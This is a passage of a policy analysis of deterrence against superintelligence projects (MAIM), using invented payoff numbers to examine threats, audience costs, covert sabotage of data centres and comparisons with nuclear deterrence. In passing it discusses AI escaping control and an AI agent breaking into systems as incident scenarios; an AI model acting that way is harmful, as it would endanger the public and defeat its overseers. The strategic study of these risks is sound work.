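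Mazarr makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. If B can reach superintelligence before A strikes, its new system may be able to prevent the attack, so the threat gives B a reason to hurry. Suppose sprinting gives B an even chance of finishing first. Sprinting is then worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−10) = 25, and even the more damaging attack no longer deters B.

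#### What a threat might achieve without stopping B

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if B continues its project. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it foresaw the escalating interventions they describe. They hope only to hold off a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

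They reply in part that threats slow the race, because B would have to spend heavily on protection and would have less left for research. The dispersal example shows how this could work, although a threat would slow B only if B took it seriously enough to spend the money.

They also argue that threats can steer B away from the riskiest methods. A would tie its threats to particular dangers, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI work alone. This is probably the best answer to the RAND objection, because B no longer has to give up its whole programme. Suppose A would tolerate slower research under human supervision, and that this is worth 25 to B. Without a threat, B would choose to race, which is worth 60. Under threat of the cheaper attack, racing is worth only 10, so B chooses the slower path, even though the same threat could not have made it stop completely. A would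 still need to tell the two kinds of research apart.

Hendrycks and Khoja end their reply by arguing that threats reveal intentions. If B hardens its project and refuses inspections and negotiations despite repeated warnings, they say, other states will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. This is less convincing, because a state with harmless plans also has reason to protect itself once somebody threatens it. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects are bids for dominance and 18 of those harden their sites. Without threats, 8 of the 80 harmless projects harden too, so a hardened project has a 69% chance of being a bid for dominance. If threats lead 48 of the harmless projects to harden, that chance falls to 27%. Refusing to negotiate may be better evidence, since a government with harmless plans would have less to lose by talking.

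### Why stopping has to be safe

A threat harsh enough to stop B can fail if B thinks it might still be attacked after halting. Racing was worth −10 to B when an attack would cost it 40. If B halts but still faces a 30% chance of that attack, halting is worth −0.3 × 40 = −12, so B races. Halting is the better choice only if the chance of being attacked afterwards is below 25%.

B could face that sort of risk even if A sincerely meant to leave it alone. Suppose A attacks whenever its intelligence services raise an alarm, and they raise a false one in one year out of ten. Over three years, B has a 27% chance of being attacked by mistake. Inspections might reduce such mistakes, but they would also show A exactly what B has and where. If B had also stopped protecting its sites, it would be easier to attack than before.

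The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in his 2024 article "Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't", which Mueller cites. A can make its threat more credible by preparing more attacks, but those preparations may also convince B that A will attack whatever B does.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM includes formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Such a commitment also differs from the assurance A needs, because A wants B to believe that it is safe if it stops and in danger if it doesn't. Mazarr would have A promise not to attack in either case, which makes sense for him because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and isn't trying to stop the project.

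B's choice also depends on what A does with its own AI. If A keeps working on superintelligence, halting might leave B 20 worse off by exposing it to domination. B would then rather race, even if it faced the more damaging attack. Delaney argues that a China worried enough to attack would probably also be willing to limit its own AI, which would make an American halt easier to obtain.

A could make halting more attractive to B as well as make racing more dangerous. Mueller's options for reassurance and reward include joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms. If halting brought B benefits worth 15, B would stop even if the attack did it only 20 worth of harm. Promises of rewards can be broken too, and Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

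| Case (all numbers invented; A is certain to attack if B races) | Racing is worth | Halting is worth | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack does no harm beyond the project | 30 | 0 | Race |
| Attack also costs B 20 | 10 | 0 | Race |
| Attack also costs B 40 | −10 | 0 | Halt |
| Cost of 40, but a halted B still faces a 30% chance of attack | −10 | −12 | Race |
| Cost of 40, but A continues its own project | −10 | −20 | Race |
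| Cost of 20, and A rewards a halt | 10 | 15 | Halt |

### B can make threats too

Besides racing or halting, B can threaten to retaliate if A attacks. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes them difficult for China to understand. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff in which the two countries haven't agreed on red lines. They also note that, under the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

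A counter-threat has its own commitment problem. In the game, B now has a third move, in which it either retaliates after an attack or accepts the damage. Retaliation would not bring back its data centres and might start a larger war, so B may prefer to accept the damage. If A expects this, it can ignore the counter-threat.

B has a better reason to retaliate if it expects more attacks, and it probably should expect them, because a single strike gains A little time. Suppose B expects to lose 20 from each of three more strikes and would lose 40 by retaliating. Retaliation is then worthwhile if it has more than a two-in-three chance of preventing those strikes. B's ability to rebuild easily therefore makes its threat to retaliate more believable.

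The choice of retaliation also matters. B could respond in kind by attacking A's AI projects, but Mueller warns that a state losing the race might gladly accept that exchange, since it would lose less than its rival. B would have to threaten something that A values more, and that threat might be less credible. Mueller notes that placing valuable sites near civilian populations is one way to make escalation look more likely, but MAIM's supporters recommend placing them far from civilians.

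Counter-threats probably work best against large attacks. Nobody could bombard American data centres anonymously, and both the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks there must be some level of attack below which nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, though neither side can be sure where it lies. A state that expects to keep its sabotage secret is harder to deter. But sabotage small enough to hide may not achieve much, so the attacks A can safely carry out may not be enough to stop B.

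### Giving way or escalating

Once attacks begin, B has to decide again whether to carry on. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that the United States would back down. He describes how a president could make that easier by saying that the country was slowing down because of its own worries about AI safety, without mentioning China. This explanation would be more plausible if the attacks had been covert, since the public would not have watched a foreign power destroy an American building.

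Open attacks would leave less room for this. Wildeford and Delaney worry that accusations of giving in to blackmail could prevent a settlement in America's interest, though they add that fear of war could push the country into one it should refuse. If China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate.

An attack could also change who makes the decisions. American companies now make many of the important choices about AI, but Delaney expects the government to become more involved if China attacks them. It might order the companies to stop, or it might take over their chips and use them all for one military project, which is roughly what the attack was meant to prevent.

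## How could a state convince a rival that it would act?

A government that is bluffing can issue the same warning as one that intends to attack, so B learns little from A's words alone. B learns more if A sends what political scientists call a costly signal, an action that a bluffing government would find too expensive or too risky. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they don't carry out a threat. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for example on moving troops, that they can't recover whether or not they carry out the threat.

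### Public commitments

A's president could commit himself by announcing on television that he will destroy any data centre where B starts an intelligence recursion. If B started one and he did nothing, he might lose voters' support for embarrassing the country, a loss that Fearon calls an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a public contest in which each leader can attack, back down or wait, and backing down costs more the longer the contest lasts. In this model, the leader whose public would punish a retreat more heavily is less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that this helps democracies make believable threats. Audience costs can also trap both leaders, because after a while each may have more to lose by backing down than by fighting.

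Suppose that backing down would cost A's leaders *a*, measured on the same scale as the other losses. They will then attack when

*p* × *q* × *L* + *a* > *C*.

If *a* is 10, the threshold for *p* falls from 0.4 in the starting case to 0.2, so B has to expect an attack from some leaders who would otherwise have held back. A loses nothing by making the announcement if B stops. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they run a greater risk of war.

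This works less well for AI than for most crises. Voters can see an invasion on the news, but perhaps only A's intelligence services would know that B had started a recursion. A president who didn't want to fight could call the evidence inconclusive, and few people could contradict him. If he thinks there is only a 30% chance that voters will find out, his expected audience cost drops from 10 to 3 and the threshold goes back up to 0.34. He could publish the evidence, but then B might work out how his spies got it.

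A public threat is harder for A to abandon, but it is also harder for B to obey, because B's leaders would have to stop the project in front of their own people. Shuhei Kurizaki argues in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that private threats can work because they let the other side yield without humiliation.

#### Do leaders really pay for empty threats?

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided threats they couldn't back out of, and voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched what the leader had said earlier. Authoritarian governments threatened by a democracy did not reason about its voters as the theory predicts. Audience costs did play a secondary part in a few cases where the public was already hawkish.

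Experiments give the theory more support. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in versions where the president had first threatened to intervene. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some of this disapproval comes from people who dislike the threat itself, so not all of it pushes a leader to carry out the threat.

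Kenneth Schultz had already explained, in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001), why audience costs might be hard to find in the historical record. Leaders who expect to be punished heavily for an empty threat will avoid making one, so the largest costs are never observed. This is a good reason not to treat Snyder and Borghard's result as proof that audience costs are small. But it doesn't help A much, because if leaders avoid binding threats, B will seldom face one.

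China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they can still make it harder for themselves to back down. Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) compares two crises with the United States. Beijing allowed protests after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and prevented them after American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001. Protests are hard to suppress and may turn against the government, so allowing them can show resolve. But street protests need a grievance people recognise, such as the deaths of compatriots, and an American training run seems unlikely to provide one.

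American voters may not put much pressure on a president to act either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good". It also quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to ban artificial superintelligence, but her immediate target is the American laboratories. A voter who agreed with her might be furious with a president who let those laboratories continue, but no more willing to bomb Chinese ones.

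### Visible preparation

A could instead sink costs by openly building up the forces and intelligence services it would need for an attack. B might reason that a government that didn't intend to act wouldn't spend so much on preparations. Even the intervention exercise that CNAS recommends would be a small step of this kind.

A real threat is hard to prove because a successful bluff would be worth a great deal. In the starting case, leaders who put *p* at 0.3 would not attack, but B's project still gives them an expected loss of 30, so they would spend up to 30 to frighten B into stopping. Leaders who put *p* at 0.5 would attack, with an expected loss of 45, so they would spend up to 45 to make B stop without an attack. To prove that they aren't bluffing, they have to spend more than 30, even though the retaliation they risk by attacking adds only 20 to their losses. An ordinary increase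 in the cyber budget therefore won't prove much.

Money that A has already spent gives it a new reason to attack only if it bought something useful. Slantchev argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that mobilising troops is expensive but also improves a state's prospects if it fights. If A's preparations raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 70%, the threshold for *p* would fall from 0.4 to 0.29. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks recommends such preparations, arguing that better American espionage and cyberattack capabilities would make deterrence more credible.

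Cyber weapons, however, are hard to demonstrate. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2017) explains that a state which reveals how it could break into a system allows its rival to fix the weakness. A state can parade a missile and still fire it later, but proving that it can carry out a cyberattack often means losing the ability to do so. The rival may therefore have to take the state's word for the attacks that the state would be most willing to carry out.

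### Allies and standing orders

A could also give itself more to lose from backing down by promising its allies that it would stop B from reaching superintelligence. If it broke that promise, they might trust it less about everything else. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell found in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that states honoured about three-quarters of the alliance commitments that came due in wars between 1816 and 1944.

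Those commitments mostly concerned wars, and a training run is not an attack. During the Cold War, the United States made its promise to defend West Berlin more believable by keeping a garrison there. The garrison could not have stopped the Soviet army, but taking the city would have meant killing Americans, and Schelling thought that the United States could hardly have stood aside after that. There is no obvious equivalent for AI, because B can finish a superintelligence on its own territory without attacking foreign soldiers. A would still have to decide to start the fighting.

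Allies might also hold A back. Japan or South Korea could suffer Chinese retaliation for an American strike, and would want a say beforehand. China has the opposite problem, since its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which gives it few allies to disappoint. (A treaty that bound its members to act against a forbidden project would be a stronger commitment than an ordinary alliance pledge.)

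A could go further and take the decision away from its leaders. It might give a commander standing orders to attack once the intelligence services reported a breach, or build a system that attacked without any human decision. If B believed that nobody could cancel the attack, A's doubts at the last moment would no longer matter. But A would lose the chance to correct a mistake. With the weaker intelligence service in the earlier example, 190 of every 270 alarms were false, so about seven in ten of an automatic system's attacks would hit a harmless project. B may also not believe that the arrangement is binding, since a president can normally withdraw a standing order.

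The United States and China may also have ruled out the fully automatic version. On 20 November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that the agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The agreement would allow a president to delegate the decision to a general. It is unclear whether a quiet cyberattack on a data centre would count as a major military operation.

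B could use a similar device to promise restraint. A's motive for attacking depends heavily on B's inability to commit to restraint once B is stronger. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its model specs, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave. Under this rule, the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a new AI without the same safeguard. He doubts that the United States would bind itself so tightly, and China would also need a way to check that the rule was in the system and worked. If both governments could manage this, it would reduce the need for threats.

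### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are too terrible for a leader to carry out deliberately. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* proposes an alternative, the threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who would never choose war might still do something that makes an accidental war slightly more likely, and keep doing it until the other side gives way. In a dispute over AI, A might put its forces on alert, or send ships and aircraft closer to B's. Each week this continued, a nervous officer or a misread radar screen could start a war that neither government wanted.

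Suppose the alerts create a 3% risk of war each month, and B values superintelligence at 60 and war at −200 (all invented numbers). If B needs another year, the chance of war before it finishes is 31%. The expected value of continuing is 0.69 × 60 − 0.31 × 200, or about −20, so B stops. If B needs only two more months, the chance of war is 6% and the expected value is about 45, so B continues.

With these numbers, B would stop if it had nine months left but continue if it had eight. A therefore has to create the risk early, when its own leaders are least convinced that they need to, or create a much larger risk later. Either way, A shares the danger. A must also be able to end the risk as soon as B complies, or B gains nothing by stopping. A government can call off an alert fairly easily, but it may not be able to calm a crisis it has let continue for months.

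### Does backing down ruin later threats?

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied records of how governments judged their opponents during crises. He found that they considered whether the opponent had the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to. They paid little attention to whether it had backed down before, though leaders often argue that they must carry out one threat so that rivals will believe the next.

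One of Press's cases is Berlin. In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He set another in 1961 and let that pass too. Press finds that American officials took Khrushchev's threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, and that during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 they feared he would move against Berlin. Under the reputation theory, they should have stopped taking him seriously after the missed deadlines.

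Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo defend the older view in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They find statistically that states that have backed down face more challenges afterwards. They argue that studies of crises can miss this because reputation may matter most earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a crisis. That seems a fair criticism of Press, whose evidence begins once a crisis is under way. But states that back down may also face more challenges because they are weaker or care less about what is at stake, which statistics capture poorly.

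Both sides have cited Syria as evidence. In August 2012, President Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a red line. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to the American government. Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress for approval, which Congress seemed likely to refuse. He dropped the plan when Russia helped arrange for Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons.

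Critics say that this retreat encouraged Russia to seize Crimea about six months later. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when the United States was fighting two wars and could hardly have seemed reluctant to use force. Press would probably explain the seizure of Crimea by the fact that Russia cared far more about Ukraine than the United States did. Frank Harvey and John Mitton argue in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016) that the threat against Syria worked, partly because of America's record of using force elsewhere. Their evidence is that Syria gave up weapons it had previously refused even to acknowledge. Syria did not give up all of them, though, and when it used sarin in April 2017, the United States responded with missile strikes of the kind Obama had called off.

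Syria is a poor test of what happens after a state backs down, because it is unclear whether the United States did. It is better evidence about audience costs. Polls in September 2013 showed more Americans against the strikes than for them, so Obama might have lost more support by carrying out his threat than by dropping it.

In a dispute over AI, a state has reason to protect its reputation for carrying out threats only if it expects to make more of them. If B's superintelligence would give B lasting dominance, A will have no later threats to keep credible and must justify an attack by its immediate benefits. A's reputation matters more for early, modest red lines, such as limits on the size of training runs, because A expects to draw others afterwards. Delaney's worry that Americans will dismiss a Chinese threat because of past "final warnings" also assumes that reputation counts. But reputation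 can mislead. In October 1950, China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would fight if American troops entered North Korea. Washington largely took this for a bluff, and within weeks Chinese troops had crossed the border.

### Hidden sabotage and open attacks

Those troops crossed in secret to surprise the Americans, so the crossing did not make the warning more believable. A state planning covert sabotage also gives up the chance to make its threat more believable by preparing openly.

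Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will sabotage one of its training runs, and the run then fails. If 80% of sabotaged runs fail and 30% of other runs do, the failure raises B's estimate that somebody sabotaged this run only to about 23%, so B will probably blame its own engineers first. If the saboteur were equally likely to be A or one other rival, B would put the chance that A sabotaged the run at about 11%.

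Even if B could prove that A was responsible, it would learn little about A's resolve. In the attack condition, a cyberattack with little risk of retaliation was worthwhile for leaders who put *p* above 0.1, while the riskier attack was worthwhile only above 0.4. An attack with so little risk that almost any government would carry it out doesn't show which governments would do something more dangerous.

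An open attack shows more resolve, because A accepts the risk of retaliation. But B might then retaliate, especially since its leaders would find it harder to ignore an attack that their citizens know about. A could instead sabotage the project secretly and then privately tell B's government that it was responsible. Austin Carson describes a partial precedent in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2016). Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War, and American officials knew but kept quiet because they feared public demands to widen the war. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that rivals can use such operations to show each other resolve without their publics knowing. Sabotage of an AI company would be harder to keep secret, because many employees might find out and not all of them would be obliged to keep quiet.

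Delaney thinks gradual escalation could show that a state is serious and where its red lines are. He also mentions milder pressure outside the escalation ladder, including sanctions and export controls, some of which the United States already applies. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such controls show that the United States will give up some business to slow Chinese AI. They are weak evidence that it would go to war over Chinese AI, because a government that only wanted to stay ahead commercially might impose the same rules. B may also read a series of small measures as a sign that A is afraid to take a large one.

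Supporters of covert sabotage can reply that denial doesn't require B to know who attacked it. If B expects projects like this to fail, it has less reason to pay for one. Suppose a project costs B 30 and success is worth 90. If B expects half of such projects to fail, the expected value of trying is 0.5 × 90 − 30 = 15, so B goes ahead. If it expects three-quarters to fail, the expected value is −7.5, so B gives up.

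This reply has merit, but sabotage discourages B only if B expects the failures to continue, and an unexplained failure looks like something better engineers could fix. If B finds the sabotage, it can block that route. Denial also requires A to succeed repeatedly, whereas A may never have to carry out a threat of punishment that B believes. And A can't offer B an assurance while staying anonymous, because B doesn't know whom to ask how to make the failures stop.

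### What governments have said

In his March 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks was describing a possible future in which more decision-makers believed that AI would soon be very powerful. He was careful not to claim that China was already talking about such threats. American and Chinese leaders had discussed military AI by then, and their public statements about their 2026 AI talks have mostly been about cooperation.

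CNAS reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. At the end of September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence". The Trump administration uses that name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence.

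Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in September, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, and the two sides set the next for 27 November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

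When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times. Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report. The report adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

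Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way declaration the same day. The Romanian report *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* (HotNews.ro) lists its four points: reform of the United Nations, energy supplies, the immunity of state officials and the prevention of nuclear war. AI is not among them, and Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, doesn't list a rival's AI research among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

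None of these statements threatens force over AI development. They are mostly summit announcements and remarks to the press, where such a threat is unlikely to appear, so one could still exist in other military doctrine, private talks or classified plans. But a plan kept secret from a rival can't deter it, and on this public record neither Washington nor Beijing has staked its reputation on stopping the other's project. In one of the more hostile statements, Bessent told CNBC that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. But that is an argument for racing, and a government that plans to stay ahead has less need to threaten force.

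The incident channel is meant for reporting AI incidents, but it might still help a state make a threat or explain that a limited act of sabotage was not the start of a war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Triolo notes that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

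Threats of force could discourage states from reporting that they have lost control of a system. If state B loses control of a system for a few hours and tells state A, A may be able to help contain the damage. But if A has threatened to attack any project that gets out of control, B's report would also give A evidence that its condition for attacking has been met, so B may not report the incident.

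## How does the threat differ from nuclear deterrence?

Nobody can yet study how threats of force over AI work in practice, but nuclear deterrence has a record of more than seventy years. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call the absence of total war between the United States and the Soviet Union one of the great successes of the 20th century, and think nuclear deterrence was central to it. How much we can infer from this about AI depends on why deterrence worked.

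### How mutual assured destruction works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that both sides have to recognise this.

Nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can survive a first strike. Nuclear powers keep missiles in submarines, in buried silos or on moving trucks so that an attacker can't destroy them all at once. Suppose A has 400 warheads and B's surprise attack destroys 95% of them. A still has 20, which could destroy 20 cities. Even with thousands more warheads, B couldn't attack safely unless it could find those last 20. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to devastate its enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

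A must also know whom to hit and be willing to retaliate. Satellites and radar can usually show where missiles came from, and nobody would need to debate whether a nuclear attack had crossed a line. A's willingness is more doubtful, because retaliation would not bring its people back, so A has the usual commitment problem. But the harm from retaliation is so large that even a small chance of it can deter. If B would gain 50 from a first strike and lose 1,000 from retaliation, it has reason to hold back as long as it thinks retaliation is more than 5% likely. Assurance is also fairly easy, because A has no cause to retaliate for an attack that never happens.

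According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, the threat of mutual destruction eventually led both superpowers to give preemption a smaller role in their nuclear war plans.

### Forbidding an attack or forbidding an invention

| | Nuclear deterrence under MAD | Threat against a superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat forbids | Using a weapon that both sides already have | Building a technology that neither side has yet |
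| When the response comes | After an attack | Before B finishes the project |
| How often A must act | Never, if deterrence works | Perhaps repeatedly, because B can rebuild |
| What one failure costs | Nuclear war | Some time at first; near the end, possibly domination or loss of control |
| What a lead changes | Little, while the weaker side's forces can survive | Possibly everything, if the leader's AI can protect the project |

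Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state gives up much less by complying than it would by abandoning a superintelligence project, because it can keep its whole arsenal and only has to refrain from using it. A threat against a superintelligence project therefore has to outweigh a much larger gain, even though losing some data centres is far less harmful than losing 20 cities.

States do sometimes forbid each other to build nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney note in a footnote that, under MAD, the official nuclear powers can keep their weapons, but other countries cross a red line if they build one. MAIM therefore resembles nonproliferation more than it resembles MAD. But they think building a bomb is a clearer and more visible act than some forms of AI development would be.

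A threat against a superintelligence project also doesn't have to last as long as nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the absence of nuclear war has made people complacent about a system that is almost certain to fail in the long run. If a threat has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. A threat that only has to last a few years can therefore be much less reliable than MAD and still be useful.

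A lead in AI may also end the vulnerability that the threat depends on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that deploying AGI weapons first could bring an irreversible advantage, which creates an incentive for a "digital first-strike", whereas MAD removes most of the reward for moving first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any AI deterrence regime to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If a future project needed only a few ordinary buildings, rivals would have trouble finding and threatening it.

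### Seven features of MAD

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction (MAD) work. There is a clear red line, both sides can see an attack coming, and they know who launched it. The victim's forces survive and its retaliation gets through. The weapons are hard to lose control of. Each side understands all this and knows the other does too.

They argue that MAIM lacks four of these: the clear red line, the visibility, the known attacker and the mutual understanding. They consider the other three uncertain. The attacker could be hard to identify, they argue, because an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, or attack as an autonomous swarm with no obvious operator. They also argue that a state might not be able to store an advanced AI as safely as a nuclear warhead, which is inert until somebody launches it and can be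 kept for decades in the hope of never using it.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one paper will make governments understand MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in any such system someone always fails to get the word. President Kennedy said much the same in October 1962, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They describe the parallel with MAD as "pedagogical" and say that the argument for MAIM rests on particular features of AI. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it disrupts a project as soon as it sees an imminent threat. They call this preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, although most strategists would call an attack on an unfinished project preventive. They add that even anonymous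 sabotage can deter.

The reply answers two of the seven points well. A doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike, because B hasn't struck, and A usually knows whose data centre it is looking at. The danger of losing control of AI also partly supports MAIM, since it gives other states a reason to intervene. But A still needs a recognisable red line, a way to observe the project and a good chance of success. It needs some of these more than a nuclear power does, because it has to act before anything terrible has happened.

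Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that MAD has succeeded even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure second-strike forces, have sometimes been under strain. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects MAIM to be perfect. But MAD could tolerate a lot of doubt because the harm it threatened was so great. In the nuclear example above, B held back if it thought retaliation was more than 5% likely, whereas in the earlier example of a race to superintelligence, B stopped only if it thought an attack was at least 86% likely.

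### What the comparison still contributes

If MAIM should not be judged by the standards of MAD, the success of MAD is not evidence that MAIM will work, though its supporters have sometimes suggested that it is. In TIME, they wrote that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly had given way to the stability of MAD, and that AI might soon follow a parallel path. But the American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The closest AI equivalent of MAD would be two countries that both had superintelligence and could not disarm each other, whereas MAIM is meant to stop either country from building it. One commenter who defends MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay accepts that MAD is a much more stable form of mutual vulnerability.

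The comparison with nuclear deterrence does contribute the idea that vulnerability can be worth preserving. The best-known example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which Hendrycks et al. and Barnett and Scher both cite. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

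Missile defences can encourage a first strike. Suppose B's shield stops 90% of incoming warheads. If A launches all 400 of its warheads, 40 get through, so the shield hardly protects B. But if B attacks first and leaves A with only 20, just two get through. B might therefore be tempted to attack, and A, knowing this, might feel it had to launch first.

MAIM's rule against hardening data centres only partly copies the ABM Treaty. The treaty left cities exposed so that neither side would dare to attack, whereas MAIM's rule would leave data centres exposed so that a rival could attack them if necessary. Cold War strategists generally thought that vulnerable cities were stabilising but that vulnerable weapons were dangerous, because they invite a first strike. A data centre is like a city in that B values it, and like a weapon in that A fears what it might produce.

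This helps explain how people can draw opposite lessons from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller favour resilience over vulnerability, but they also say they take inspiration from the developments that stabilised it. Their lesson seems better if the main danger is a mistaken or opportunistic attack, while MAIM's seems better if the main danger is the project itself and rivals can recognise it in time.

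### The "suicide region"

MAD works partly because a greater potential disaster makes both sides more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that this doesn't hold in a race to AGI.

He starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. The strike has a chance *π* of disarming the rival, which would be worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. The strike itself costs *I*. Its expected value is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, while waiting is worth zero because peace continues. Striking therefore pays only if *V* is above

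*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, *V*\* is 102 when the strike has an even chance of disarming the rival and 910 when it has a one-in-ten chance. If *D* rises to 1,000, the threshold for a strike with an even chance rises to 1,002.

For AGI, Tan uses the same expression for the payoff from deploying first, but the symbols have new meanings. *V* is the value of AGI, *π* is the chance that it stays under control, and *D* is the harm to each state from a global catastrophe if it doesn't. Waiting no longer brings peace, because the rival deploys AGI instead and keeps all the benefits. A catastrophe would still harm both states, so waiting is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*. The same term appears in the payoff from deploying first, so it cancels out when a state compares the two. Deploying first is therefore better than waiting whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*, however large *D*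 is. If *I* is 1, that threshold is only 2 when *π* is 0.5 and 10 when *π* is 0.1.

Suppose *V* is 50 and *π* is 0.5. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and following is worth −50, so each state would rather deploy first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of *V* in which this happens, here from 2 to 102, the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens it. With *D* at 1,000, it would run from 2 to 1,002.

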